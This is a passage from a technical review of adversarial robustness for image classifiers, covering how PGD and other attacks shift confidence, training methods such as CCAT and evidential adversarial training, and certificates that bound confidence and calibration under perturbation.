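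| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy under attack | Average entropy range | AUROC for unfamiliar classes, clean | AUROC for unfamiliar classes, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 0.374 | 0.836 | 0.674 |
| Gowal2021Improving_70_16 | 66.10% | 0.555 | 0.830 | 0.676 |
| Xu2023Exploring_WRN-28-10 | 63.89% | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.348 |
| Addepalli2022Efficient_RN18 | 52.48% | 0.335 | – | – |

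The attack reverses the third model's ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images, while the second model's ranking stays intact, even though the third model is only about two percentage points less accurate under attack. Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results (the fifteenth masks its gradients), the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and a narrow entropy range is about 0.44. Accuracy under attack is therefore a poor substitute for testing the confidence score.

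A narrow range isn't enough either. A network that gave every image the same score would have a range of zero, but its scores would be useless. The last model in the table has the narrowest range of the 14, yet its confidence on clean images is about 0.39 too low.

For a system that abstains, the evaluator can combine both kinds of attack into one count. Suppose that at 8/255 no attack changes the correct label of 70 out of 100 images, so accuracy under attack is 70%. If an underconfidence attack can push 50 of those 70 below the threshold, the system is certain to accept and correctly label only 20 images. The evaluator should also report the number of images outside the 70 that an attack can move to a wrong label above the threshold, since each is a potential accepted error.

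## Training classifiers whose confidence falls under attack

A standard model learns only from unaltered images, so nothing in its training limits its confidence on the images PGD produces. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. This makes the model harder to fool and usually less confident in its mistakes. The lower confidence is mostly a side effect, but some newer methods train for it directly.

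### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over the weights w of a maximum over the perturbations δ:

min over w of the average over training images (x, y) of [ max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

PGD searches for the inner maximum, and ordinary training searches for the outer minimum. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the attacked images with their true labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because images that fooled the classifier before an update may not fool it afterward.

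Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Stutz and colleagues trained with 40 PGD steps, so training took roughly 41 times as much computation as ordinary training. Some versions attack only half of each batch, which lowers the factor to about 21. The finished model runs as fast as a standard one.

A small calculation shows why confidence tends to fall. The example uses a hypothetical two-class model and 100 training images. On the unaltered images, the true class's logit is higher than the other by 3 for 80 images and by 1 for the remaining 20. The best attack lowers every lead by 2, so the model still classifies the 80 images correctly, with a lead of 1, but misclassifies the other 20, with the true logit behind by 1. In this example, training can only multiply all the logits by a factor c.

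Standard training always gains from a larger c, because every unaltered image is already right and more confidence lowers the loss. In adversarial training, a larger c also raises the loss on the 20 wrong predictions. The average loss is

0.8 · ln(1 + exp(−c)) + 0.2 · ln(1 + exp(c)),

which is lowest at c = ln 4, or about 1.39. The table compares that value with c = 5, which standard training would prefer.

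| Images | c = 1.39, unaltered | c = 1.39, attacked | c = 5, unaltered | c = 5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 images | 0.985 (right) | 0.80 (right) | 1.000 (right) | 0.993 (right) |
| 20 images | 0.80 (right) | 0.80 (wrong) | 0.993 (right) | 0.993 (wrong) |

With c = 1.39, the attacked images have a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80%, so the model is perfectly calibrated under this attack. Its confidence still can't be used to tell right predictions from wrong ones, since it is the same for both. On the unaltered images the model is underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 100%.

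Real training also changes the slopes of the logits. With smaller slopes, an attack moves the logits less and can't push an image as far past the decision boundary, so confidence in the wrong label drops further.

Stutz and colleagues describe adversarial training as enforcing high confidence on attacked images, which is correct and consistent with this account. The training target is full confidence in the true class everywhere in the ball, but the network can't reach that target on every image, and the failures hold its confidence down. Training sets no target outside the ball. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, their adversarially trained model stayed highly confident even on the meaningless mixtures in between.

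Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the size of the network and its training data. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network with seven methods. With basic data augmentation, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 ranged from 50% to 56%. The much larger RobustBench model from the previous section, Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16, reaches 70.69% accuracy. Even this model mislabels about three in ten attacked images, so its users need a way to recognise those errors.

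### 71 adversarially trained models and their standard counterparts

Grabinski and colleagues took 71 models from RobustBench's l-infinity list and trained a standard counterpart for each architecture. They attacked both groups with PGD and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. These are the average calibration errors (ECE) on CIFAR-10:

| Models | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
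| Standard | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

ECE under attack depends heavily on accuracy, so how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones is better evidence. Under PGD, the adversarially trained models were on average less confident when wrong than when right, unlike the standard models. Softmax confidence could therefore identify many of the adversarially trained models' errors. On clean images, confidence ranked predictions about equally well for both groups.

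Many of the RobustBench models were trained on additional images, but none of their standard counterparts were, so some of the difference in confidence may come from the extra data.

The adversarially trained models lost most of their advantage under Square Attack. The standard models' confidence separated attacked errors from clean correct predictions almost as well, and some standard models were more accurate than their adversarially trained counterparts. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained models overfit to gradient-based attacks like those used in their training.

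Another possible explanation is that Square Attack stops close to the decision boundary, where even a standard model has low confidence. Grabinski and colleagues describe the attack as changing the image at random until the label flips. Continuing the attack past the boundary to maximize confidence in the wrong class would help to decide between the two explanations.

Some layers also seem to affect confidence. Networks shrink their internal images between layers, and a layer that does this by keeping every second value can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one, which is called aliasing. Grabinski and other colleagues developed frequency low cut pooling to prevent this. With adversarial training, it separated right from wrong predictions better than any other pooling method in the comparison, under both PGD and Square Attack. The model using it had high confidence in its right predictions,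 with little variation between images, while the scores of another adversarially trained model with the same architecture varied widely.

There is less evidence on activation functions. Only one of the RobustBench models used activation functions other than ReLUs, with shapes that the network learns. Under attack, it remained confident in its correct predictions and was much less confident in its wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that one model is little evidence for a conclusion, and its good scores may be due to some other part of its training.

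### Labels that become less certain

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes low confidence the goal. The network learns to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes on attacked images, and the system rejects any prediction below a confidence threshold. With K classes, the training label for an image with perturbation δ is

label = λ · (one-hot true label) + (1 − λ) · 1/K, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ.

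Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The exponent ρ sets how fast the label loses certainty, and Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. For ten classes, this gives the following labels:

| Largest change, as a share of ε | λ | Label for the true class | Label for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
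| 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

At half the budget, the label is already almost uniform. Half of each batch is unaltered images with ordinary labels, so that the network still learns to classify. Stutz and colleagues hoped the network would extend the uniform prediction beyond the ball, since it is more sensible for an unfamiliar image than full confidence in one class.

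The attack has to fit this defence, because the system rejects wrong labels with low confidence. Stutz and colleagues therefore use the wrong-class objective mentioned earlier, both in training and in testing:

max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ)

Their version of PGD adds momentum. If a step doesn't improve this objective, the attack keeps the old image and reduces the step size. On the first five test images of SVHN (house numbers), these changes stopped the objective from oscillating and reached higher values in the same 40 steps. Starting from the original image also worked well, probably because a random start usually lands where the trained network's predictions are nearly flat, so the gradient gives little guidance.

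The error measure has to account for rejections. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold τ so that the system accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. The error is then

The measure is the number of images with a version in the ball that the system accepts and mislabels, divided by the number with a version in the ball that the system accepts.

The unaltered image counts as a version. If the classifier accepts at least one version of 98 out of 100 images, and the attacker can find a misclassified version that it accepts for 40 of those 98, the error is 40/98, or about 41%.

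The test combined seven attacks, including PGD with up to 1,000 steps and Square Attack with 5,000, and kept the most confident error for each image. The next table gives the resulting errors on CIFAR-10, in percent. "Half" and "all" give the share of each training batch that was adversarial. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. The l2 budget limits the length of the perturbation, the l1 budget limits the sum of its absolute changes, and the l0 budget limits the number of changes. Every model except the standard one was trained on l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

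| Attack | Standard | Adversarial (half) | Adversarial (all) | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 6.7 |
| l-infinity, 0.03 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 43.5 | 68.4 |
| l-infinity, 0.06 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 92.4 |
| l2, 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| l1, 24 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 58.8 |
| l0, 10 | 84.7 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 36.9 | 23.0 |
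| 3-pixel border | 96.7 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 72.1 | 66.1 |

CCAT does best on clean images and on the last four attacks, which its training did not include. But it does slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training at the perturbation budget used in training, and it fails almost completely when that budget is doubled. The TRADES model beats CCAT on both l-infinity tests, though it has about ten times as many weights.

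The size of the perturbations makes the l2 result less surprising. If an l2 perturbation of length 2 is spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, it changes each one by only 0.036, which is close to the training budget. An l-infinity attack at 0.06 can be even larger, with an l2 length of up to 3.3.

CCAT did better on other datasets. On SVHN, its error rose only from 39.1% to 53.1% when the budget doubled, while the half-adversarial model's error rose from 56.0% to 88.4%. On MNIST, raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased CCAT's error from 7.4% to 11.9% and that of ordinary adversarial training from 1.7% to 100%. CCAT also rejected every random-noise image that PGD had altered to raise the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarially trained models accepted more than 70% of these images.

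The SVHN results also raise doubts about the strength of the attacks. The best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, but the worst case over all 84 runs was 39.1%. For the half-adversarial model, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap for CCAT as a sign that it is harder to break. The gap also suggests that further runs would have found more errors, because an attack searching a nearly flat surface can miss many of them. CCAT's true error is therefore more uncertain than that of ordinary adversarial training.

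Another problem is that the error measure does not penalise the system for rejecting an attacked image. CCAT trains the network to be uncertain near the edge of the ball, so an attacker can probably get most images rejected with changes inside the training budget. That may be acceptable if a person can check the rejected images. But a system that has to keep working under attack needs the right label, which ordinary adversarial training tries to preserve.

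The same experiment included a Mahalanobis detector, whose error on CIFAR-10 at 0.03 was 94.1%. Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 0.875 for such distances at 8/255, but a detector with that AUROC can still miss most attacks when its threshold has to accept 99% of clean images. CCAT's error under the same requirement was lower, but still 68.4%.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues combine adversarial training with an evidential model of the kind described earlier. The model gives class k the probability α_k / S, where α_k is 1 plus the evidence for class k and S is the sum of all the α values. These probabilities are the softmax of ln α, so the ln α values act as logits. The system rejects predictions with high entropy.

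The training loss has two parts:

(loss on the clean image) + β · D(ln α for the clean image, ln α for the attacked image)

D measures how far apart the two lists are, and training uses a PGD attack with D as its objective. The clean loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, −ln(α_y / S), plus a penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

This objective trains the classifier to give the attacked image the same prediction and confidence as the clean image, whereas CCAT trains it to be uncertain on attacked images. If the attack changes each ln α_k by at most 0.1, no probability can change by more than a factor of exp(0.2), so a probability of 0.50 stays between 0.41 and 0.61. But training reduces only the changes that PGD finds, and no term in the loss directly penalizes high confidence if the label flips.

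Sournac and colleagues compared their method with six others on selective prediction. Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. At each coverage, the generalised risk is the share of all images that the system both accepts and mislabels, and AUGRC averages this over all coverages. With accuracy a and error rate e = 1 − a,

AUGRC = e²/2 + a · e · (1 − AUROC).

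A model can therefore lower its AUGRC by making fewer errors or by ranking them better. Solving the formula for AUROC separates the two effects. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with basic augmentation, averaged over three training runs. AUGRC is in percent, and the last column is calculated from the two before it. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) also alters the network's weights in a harmful direction during training. IKL-AT uses the same D as the evidential method.

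| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack at 8/255 | AUGRC, AutoAttack | Calculated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32 | 0.975 |
| Adversarial training + AWP | 85.28% | 53.57% | 11.64 | 0.965 |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 12.82 | 0.930 |
| TRADES + AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26 | 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27 | 0.932 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70 | 0.970 |

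Sournac and colleagues write that IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP are accurate under attack but comparatively weak in AUGRC, yet in their own figures both have lower (better) AUGRC than the other established methods. The calculated AUROC still supports the underlying point, because both methods rank their errors worse than plain adversarial training does. The evidential method ranks errors about as well as plain adversarial training and is nearly four percentage points more accurate under attack.

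An AUROC of 0.97 under attack is suspiciously high, since the same calculation gives only about 0.86 for the evidential model on clean images. A likely reason is that AutoAttack returns the original image when none of its attacks succeeds, so correct predictions keep their clean confidence and only wrong ones come from altered images. An attack that also lowered confidence in the correct predictions would reduce the AUROC.

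A classifier can have a high AUROC and still make errors among its most confident predictions. With a different augmentation method, a user who tolerated 5% errors among accepted predictions could accept only 26% of the images under AutoAttack with TRADES and AWP, and 23% with IKL-AT. The user could accept more with the evidential model.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the evidential part. These figures average clean and AutoAttack results for models trained with that second augmentation method, AugMix:

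| Variant | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy as the clean loss | 69.56% | 7.88 |
| No AWP | 68.46% | 8.21 |
| Cross-entropy as the attack's objective | 71.26% | 6.38 |
| Plain adversarial training, for comparison | 67.78% | 7.93 |

Without AWP, the method has a worse AUGRC than plain adversarial training, so it depends on a technique that other methods can also use. The attack aimed at the evidence was also unnecessary, since ordinary cross-entropy in the inner loop gave a slightly better AUGRC. The evidential loss on clean images seems to help. The main comparisons used AutoAttack and PGD, but a test of the confidence scores should also include an attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class.

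### Calibrating adversarially tuned CLIP

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* applies a similar idea to CLIP, which compares an image's embedding with those of short class descriptions. Earlier methods trained the image encoder to move the embeddings of attacked images towards that of the correct class description. They did not account for the image's similarity to other classes, although a photograph of a wolf, for example, should stay fairly close to "dog".

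The new method, UCAT, keeps that training signal and adds a penalty when an attacked image's evidence differs from the clean image's. It computes the evidence from the cosine similarity between the image and each class description:

α_k = exp( (cosine_k + 1) / 0.07 )

The divisor 0.07 makes these values much less extreme than CLIP's own probabilities, which use a divisor of about 0.01. If two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, dividing by 0.01 gives the first a probability of 0.993, and dividing by 0.07 gives it 0.67, but the label doesn't change. Unlike softmax probabilities, the α values also preserve the overall level of similarity, so the penalty changes if an attack raises all the similarities together.

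Training used PGD with only two steps at a budget of 1/255, on a reduced version of ImageNet. These are average accuracies over 16 datasets:

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.45% | 0.51% |
| TeCoA (earlier method) | 43.83% | 28.74% |
| TGA-ZSR (earlier method) | 49.91% | 30.52% |
| UCAT | 54.17% | 30.58% |

UCAT's advantage over the best earlier method is therefore almost entirely in clean accuracy. On satellite images, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 2.26%, compared with 11.42% for TeCoA. The researchers suggest that CLIP has learned too little about such images for its clean predictions to be worth preserving.

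*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports that, under AutoAttack at 2/255, UCAT had a lower ECE than earlier methods and its uncertainty identified errors better. Average accuracy in that test was only 20.67%, so the ECE has the problem described earlier for models that are mostly wrong. The AutoAttack runs also used only the two APGD attacks and left out the boundary attack and Square Attack. The improvement may be real, but these tests provide little evidence about budgets near 8/255.

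### Replacing the softmax

A cheaper approach changes the output formula and leaves the training images alone. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, replace the softmax with softRmax. Each class k has a target point e_k, which is 1 at position k and 0 elsewhere, and its probability depends on the distance from the network's output z to that point:

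p_k = (1 / ‖z − e_k‖²) / Σ_j (1 / ‖z − e_j‖²)

With ten classes, an output of 0.9 for one class and 0 for the rest gives that class a probability of 0.95. If the 0.9 becomes 10, the output is far from all ten targets and the probability falls to 0.12, whereas a softmax would give almost full confidence. An attack that pushes the output far in one direction therefore ends with low confidence.

Wang and Loog compared softmax and softRmax networks on MNIST under FGSM attacks. At very large budgets, the softmax network misclassified every image with a confidence of 1, while the softRmax network's confidence in its errors fell to about the level of random guessing. But FGSM takes a single step, and a large one tends to overshoot a wrong class's target point. The softRmax formula still gives a confidence of 1 at that point, so a strong attacker would use many small steps to minimise the output's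 distance to it.

Confidence probably wouldn't stay low under such an attack. Wang and Loog report only accuracy for iterative attacks. On CIFAR-10, under the basic iterative method with a budget of 0.3, softRmax's accuracy was 18.11%, compared with 4.83% for softmax. They also moved MNIST images towards the average image of another class, without using gradients. For eight of the ten target classes, this lowered softRmax's accuracy more than their white-box gradient attack did.

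They attribute this to gradients that lead away from all the classes and argue that it isn't gradient masking. Either way, the gradient attack missed errors that a cruder method found, so accuracy under gradient attacks overstates softRmax's robustness.

### Clean accuracy and underconfidence

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on unaltered images. In Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the error before any rejections was 8.3% for the standard model, 10.1% for CCAT, 16.6% for adversarial training with half-adversarial batches, and 19.4% with fully adversarial ones. CLIP lost about ten percentage points of clean accuracy when trained with UCAT at a budget of 1/255, and 19 points at 2/255.

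Stutz and colleagues use a toy problem to explain part of this loss of accuracy. The dataset has only two points, exactly ε apart and with different labels. One makes up 70% of the data and the other 30%. An attack can move each point onto the other, so adversarial training trains the classifier toward both labels at each point. The classifier learns to predict the more common label at both, so its error is 30% even on unaltered data.

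In this example, CCAT gives the attacked copies uniform labels, which favour neither class, so the clean labels alone determine the predicted class and the error is zero. At the rarer point, however, the average label gives the right class a probability of only 0.65, so CCAT has low confidence on an unaltered input.

Low confidence on clean images is common among adversarially trained models. Grabinski and colleagues found them consistently less overconfident than standard models but not always better calibrated on clean data. A user can raise their confidence with temperature scaling, here multiplying the logits by a number above 1, but this also raises confidence on attacked images. In the 100-image example, raising c from 1.39 to 2.5 increases average confidence on clean images from 0.95 to 0.98 and confidence in the wrong predictions under attack from 0.80 to 0.92.

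## Proving limits on how far an attack can move confidence

If an attack raises a classifier's confidence in a wrong label to 0.9, then confidence can go at least that high, but this doesn't rule out another image in the ball reaching 0.99. A certificate is a mathematical proof that confidence in a wrong label stays below some value everywhere in the ball, no matter which attack is used.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an adversarial image that PGD missed. After 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts on a handwritten 8, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the network still labelled it 8. An exhaustive search found an image within the same budget that the network labelled 2.

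### From bounded logits to bounded confidence

Suppose a proof shows that each logit z_k stays between a lower limit l_k and an upper limit u_k throughout the ball. A class's softmax probability rises with its own logit and falls as the others rise, so the worst case for class k puts its own logit at the top of its range and all the others at the bottom:

p_k ≤ exp(u_k) / ( exp(u_k) + Σ_(j≠k) exp(l_j) )

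In a two-class model, if the wrong logit is at most 1.2 and the right one at least 0.7 throughout the perturbation ball, confidence in the wrong class is at most 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.622. These bounds allow the wrong logit to exceed the right one, so the attack might still change the label. But a system that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.7 will reject every wrong label in the ball. A bound on confidence can therefore protect a user even when nobody can prove that the label holds.

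### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get such limits for the l-infinity ball is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a range for every number through the network, layer by layer. Each range has a centre and a radius. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b,

new centre = W · centre + b, and new radius = |W| · radius,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of the range. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

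For the three-pixel classifier from the earlier examples, with ε = 0.1, the true logit's lead has a centre of 1.0 and a radius of 0.9, so its proven minimum is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. PGD reached exactly this minimum because the classifier is linear.

In deeper networks the ranges become too wide because the calculation ignores that several numbers depend on the same input. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the true logit is 3h and the other is 2h. If the two logits are bounded separately, the true logit is at least 2.4 and the other is at most 2.4, so the proven lead is zero. But the actual lead is 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 0.8. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem in the last layer by bounding the difference between logits directly, but the ranges still become too wide in earlier layers.

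The resulting bounds are often too wide to be useful on an ordinary network, so Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have narrower bounds. They set the true class's logit to its lower bound and the other logits to their upper bounds, computed the cross-entropy of this worst case, and added it to the ordinary loss. In 2018, this method produced a CIFAR-10 network with a verified error rate of 67.96% at 8/255, which means that about 32% of the test images were proven to stay correctly classified under any perturbation of that size.

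Complete verifiers get exact answers by splitting the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that their running time can grow exponentially with network size, and that they can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. The best current methods train on a mixture of the attack's result and the proven bound. If the true class's logit leads by 0.8 after a PGD attack, and IBP can only prove that it trails by no more than 1.2, a mixture with 25% weight on the proven bound trains on a lead of 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3.

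Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves the classifier labels correctly throughout the ball. It can't exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. If 55 of 100 images survive AutoAttack and a verifier certifies 40, the true worst-case accuracy lies between 40% and 55%, because the 15 images that survive but aren't certified are undecided. The paper tests a seven-layer network at budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on a reduced ImageNet.

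### Lipschitz bounds and conversion between norms

Another kind of proof limits how fast the logits can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a perturbation of l2 length r never moves its list of logits by more than L · r. A label flip requires the logit margin to be at most √2 times the length of that movement, by the inequality of Kalita and Singh described earlier. So no perturbation of length r can flip the label if

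margin > √2 · L · r.

With a margin of 5 and L = 2, the label does not change up to r = 1.77. At r = 1 the margin is at least 2.17, so confidence is at least 0.898 for a two-class model and at least 0.49 for a ten-class model.

Finding a small valid L is the hard part. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid L quickly, but it is larger than necessary. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, and the certified length shrinks from 1.77 to 0.003. The usual proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem.

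These certificates limit the l2 length, but most PGD experiments limit each pixel value. If all d pixel values change by ε, the l2 length is ε · √d, so an l2 radius r guarantees only

ε = r / √d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, whose square root is 55.4. A certified l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.5/55.4, which is 0.009, or 2.3/255. Covering an l-infinity radius of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only 0.33/255. The l2 certificate also covers some changes outside that l-infinity ball, such as moving a single pixel value by 0.5.

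### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids having to analyse the network's layers. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the vote can't change much. If p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, then Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the label up to an l2 radius of

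R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, the radius is 0.5. Because p comes from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the system has to use that classifier and pay for all the noisy copies.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and an error chance of 0.001. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.95, well short of the 1.74 needed to cover perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Adding more noise could increase the radius but would make the images harder to classify.

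Voting also discards confidence, since a copy with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. Kumar and colleagues found that the certified radius was hardly correlated with the network's confidence, and that some ImageNet pictures had low scores but large radii.

They therefore average the softmax scores of the noisy copies and certify the average. If a class has an average score s, then after any perturbation of length R its score lies between

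Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ).

If a wrong class has an average score of 0.05 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, no perturbation of L2 length 0.25 can raise that average above 0.26. At length 0.5, the limit is 0.64. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation is guaranteed to stay within these lengths only if it changes each color value by at most 1.15/255 or 2.3/255, respectively.

The formula assumes the worst arrangement of scores with that average, in which every copy scores either 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues get a tighter limit from the full distribution. Suppose half the copies score 0.9 for the predicted class and half score 0.6, an average of 0.75. For R = σ, the simple formula guarantees a score of only 0.37. But every copy still scores at least 0.6 after the attack, and the share scoring 0.9 can fall from 50% to no less than 16%, so the average stays at or above 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.65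 (ignoring sampling error). In their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, the tighter limit certified many more images at a given confidence.

### Certifying calibration

Limiting each image's confidence doesn't by itself limit how far confidence can differ from accuracy over a whole dataset. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) start with images that have a label certified by smoothing and a confidence within a known range, then look for the worst calibration those ranges allow.

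Given limits on each prediction's confidence, the worst-case Brier score is easy to find. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it is worst when every right prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest. The worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to find because errors in the same bin can cancel. Suppose a right prediction has confidence 0.60 and a wrong one 0.65. Both fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where accuracy is 0.5 and average confidence is 0.625, so ECE is 0.125. Raising the right prediction's confidence to 0.71 improves the Brier score but moves that prediction into the next bin, which raises ECE to 0.47.

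Emde and colleagues therefore search over both the confidences and the assignment of images to bins. Their solver may miss the worst assignment, so the result, unlike their Brier bound, isn't a proven upper limit. They call it an approximate certified calibration error. These are their CIFAR-10 results for models whose certified accuracy is close to the best at each radius. The l-infinity column comes from the conversion above.

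| l2 radius | Guaranteed l-infinity budget | Certified accuracy | Calibration error, adversarial training | Calibration error, best calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23/255 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.92/255 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 4.6/255 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The last column is for models that Emde and colleagues fine-tuned on perturbations chosen to worsen calibration. The fine-tuning helped at the larger radii on CIFAR-10 but made a difference of only 1% to 2% on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, even the better model could have a calibration error of about 41% on images whose labels smoothing keeps the attacker from changing, so the confidence scores for those labels can be almost uninformative.

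Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried a cheaper method on 11 sets of medical images, with no retraining and no noisy copies. For each confidence bin they bound the gap between accuracy and confidence, for perturbations up to an l2 radius of R, by

clean gap + sampling error + L · R.

Here L is the steepest slope of the confidence score among the clean images in the bin. With a clean gap of 0.03, 200 images and L = 2, the bound at the paper's radius of 0.1 is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.33. Even for a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels, that radius is guaranteed to cover only attacks that change each colour value by at most 0.53/255, about half a brightness step.

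On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the training images, the bound held under PGD in 91% of bins for the smallest transformer and 95% for a convolutional network. Using the calibration error measured on PGD-attacked images as the bound worked in only 44% of bins for the same transformer. But the bound was very loose. The observed gap can't exceed 1, and the average distance between it and the bound was 0.32 for the transformer and 0.49 for the convolutional network. On the other three datasets, the convolutional network's bound held in only 23% of bins under PGD.

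A proven bound should fail far less often, and I don't think this one should be called a "certificate". L is the slope at the clean image, and the slope can be much steeper elsewhere in the ball. For example, a two-class model with a margin of 9 has a confidence of 0.9999, where the slope is almost zero. If the slope stayed the same, an attack that removed the whole margin would lower confidence by about 0.001, but it actually lowers it by about 0.5. The sampling term also comes from a formula for random error, which doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately flips labels. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that they use an approximation and describe the work as exploratory.

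### The conformal no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh's certificate requires no Lipschitz constant, but it covers only mild random changes. They apply the six alterations from their consistency score (blur, slight rotation and so on) to 1,000 unlabelled images and record √2 times the largest movement of the logits for each image. To allow a failure rate β of 5%, they set the threshold at the 951st smallest of these values and certify a new image if its logit margin exceeds that threshold.

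In the proof, a certified image has a margin above the threshold, so an alteration can flip it only if √2 times the logit movement also exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000 images, the probability of this is at most 5%. The table gives the results of 84 runs on four datasets.

| Allowed failure rate β | Share of images certified | Share certified and flipped | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
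|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run broke the guarantee, but the 5% it allows is a share of all images. With 23.2% certified, about a fifth of the certified images could flip without violating it. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on another set of photographs.

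None of this holds against an adversary. PGD searches for the direction that moves the logits furthest, but the threshold is based only on how far blur and the other alterations move them. An attacked image is also not a random draw from the same source as the 1,000. Worse, PGD raises the margin of the wrong label, so an attacked image may pass the threshold more easily than a clean one. The certificate would then correctly indicate that a slight blur is unlikely to change the label, even though the label is wrong.

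### Small radii or open-ended attacks

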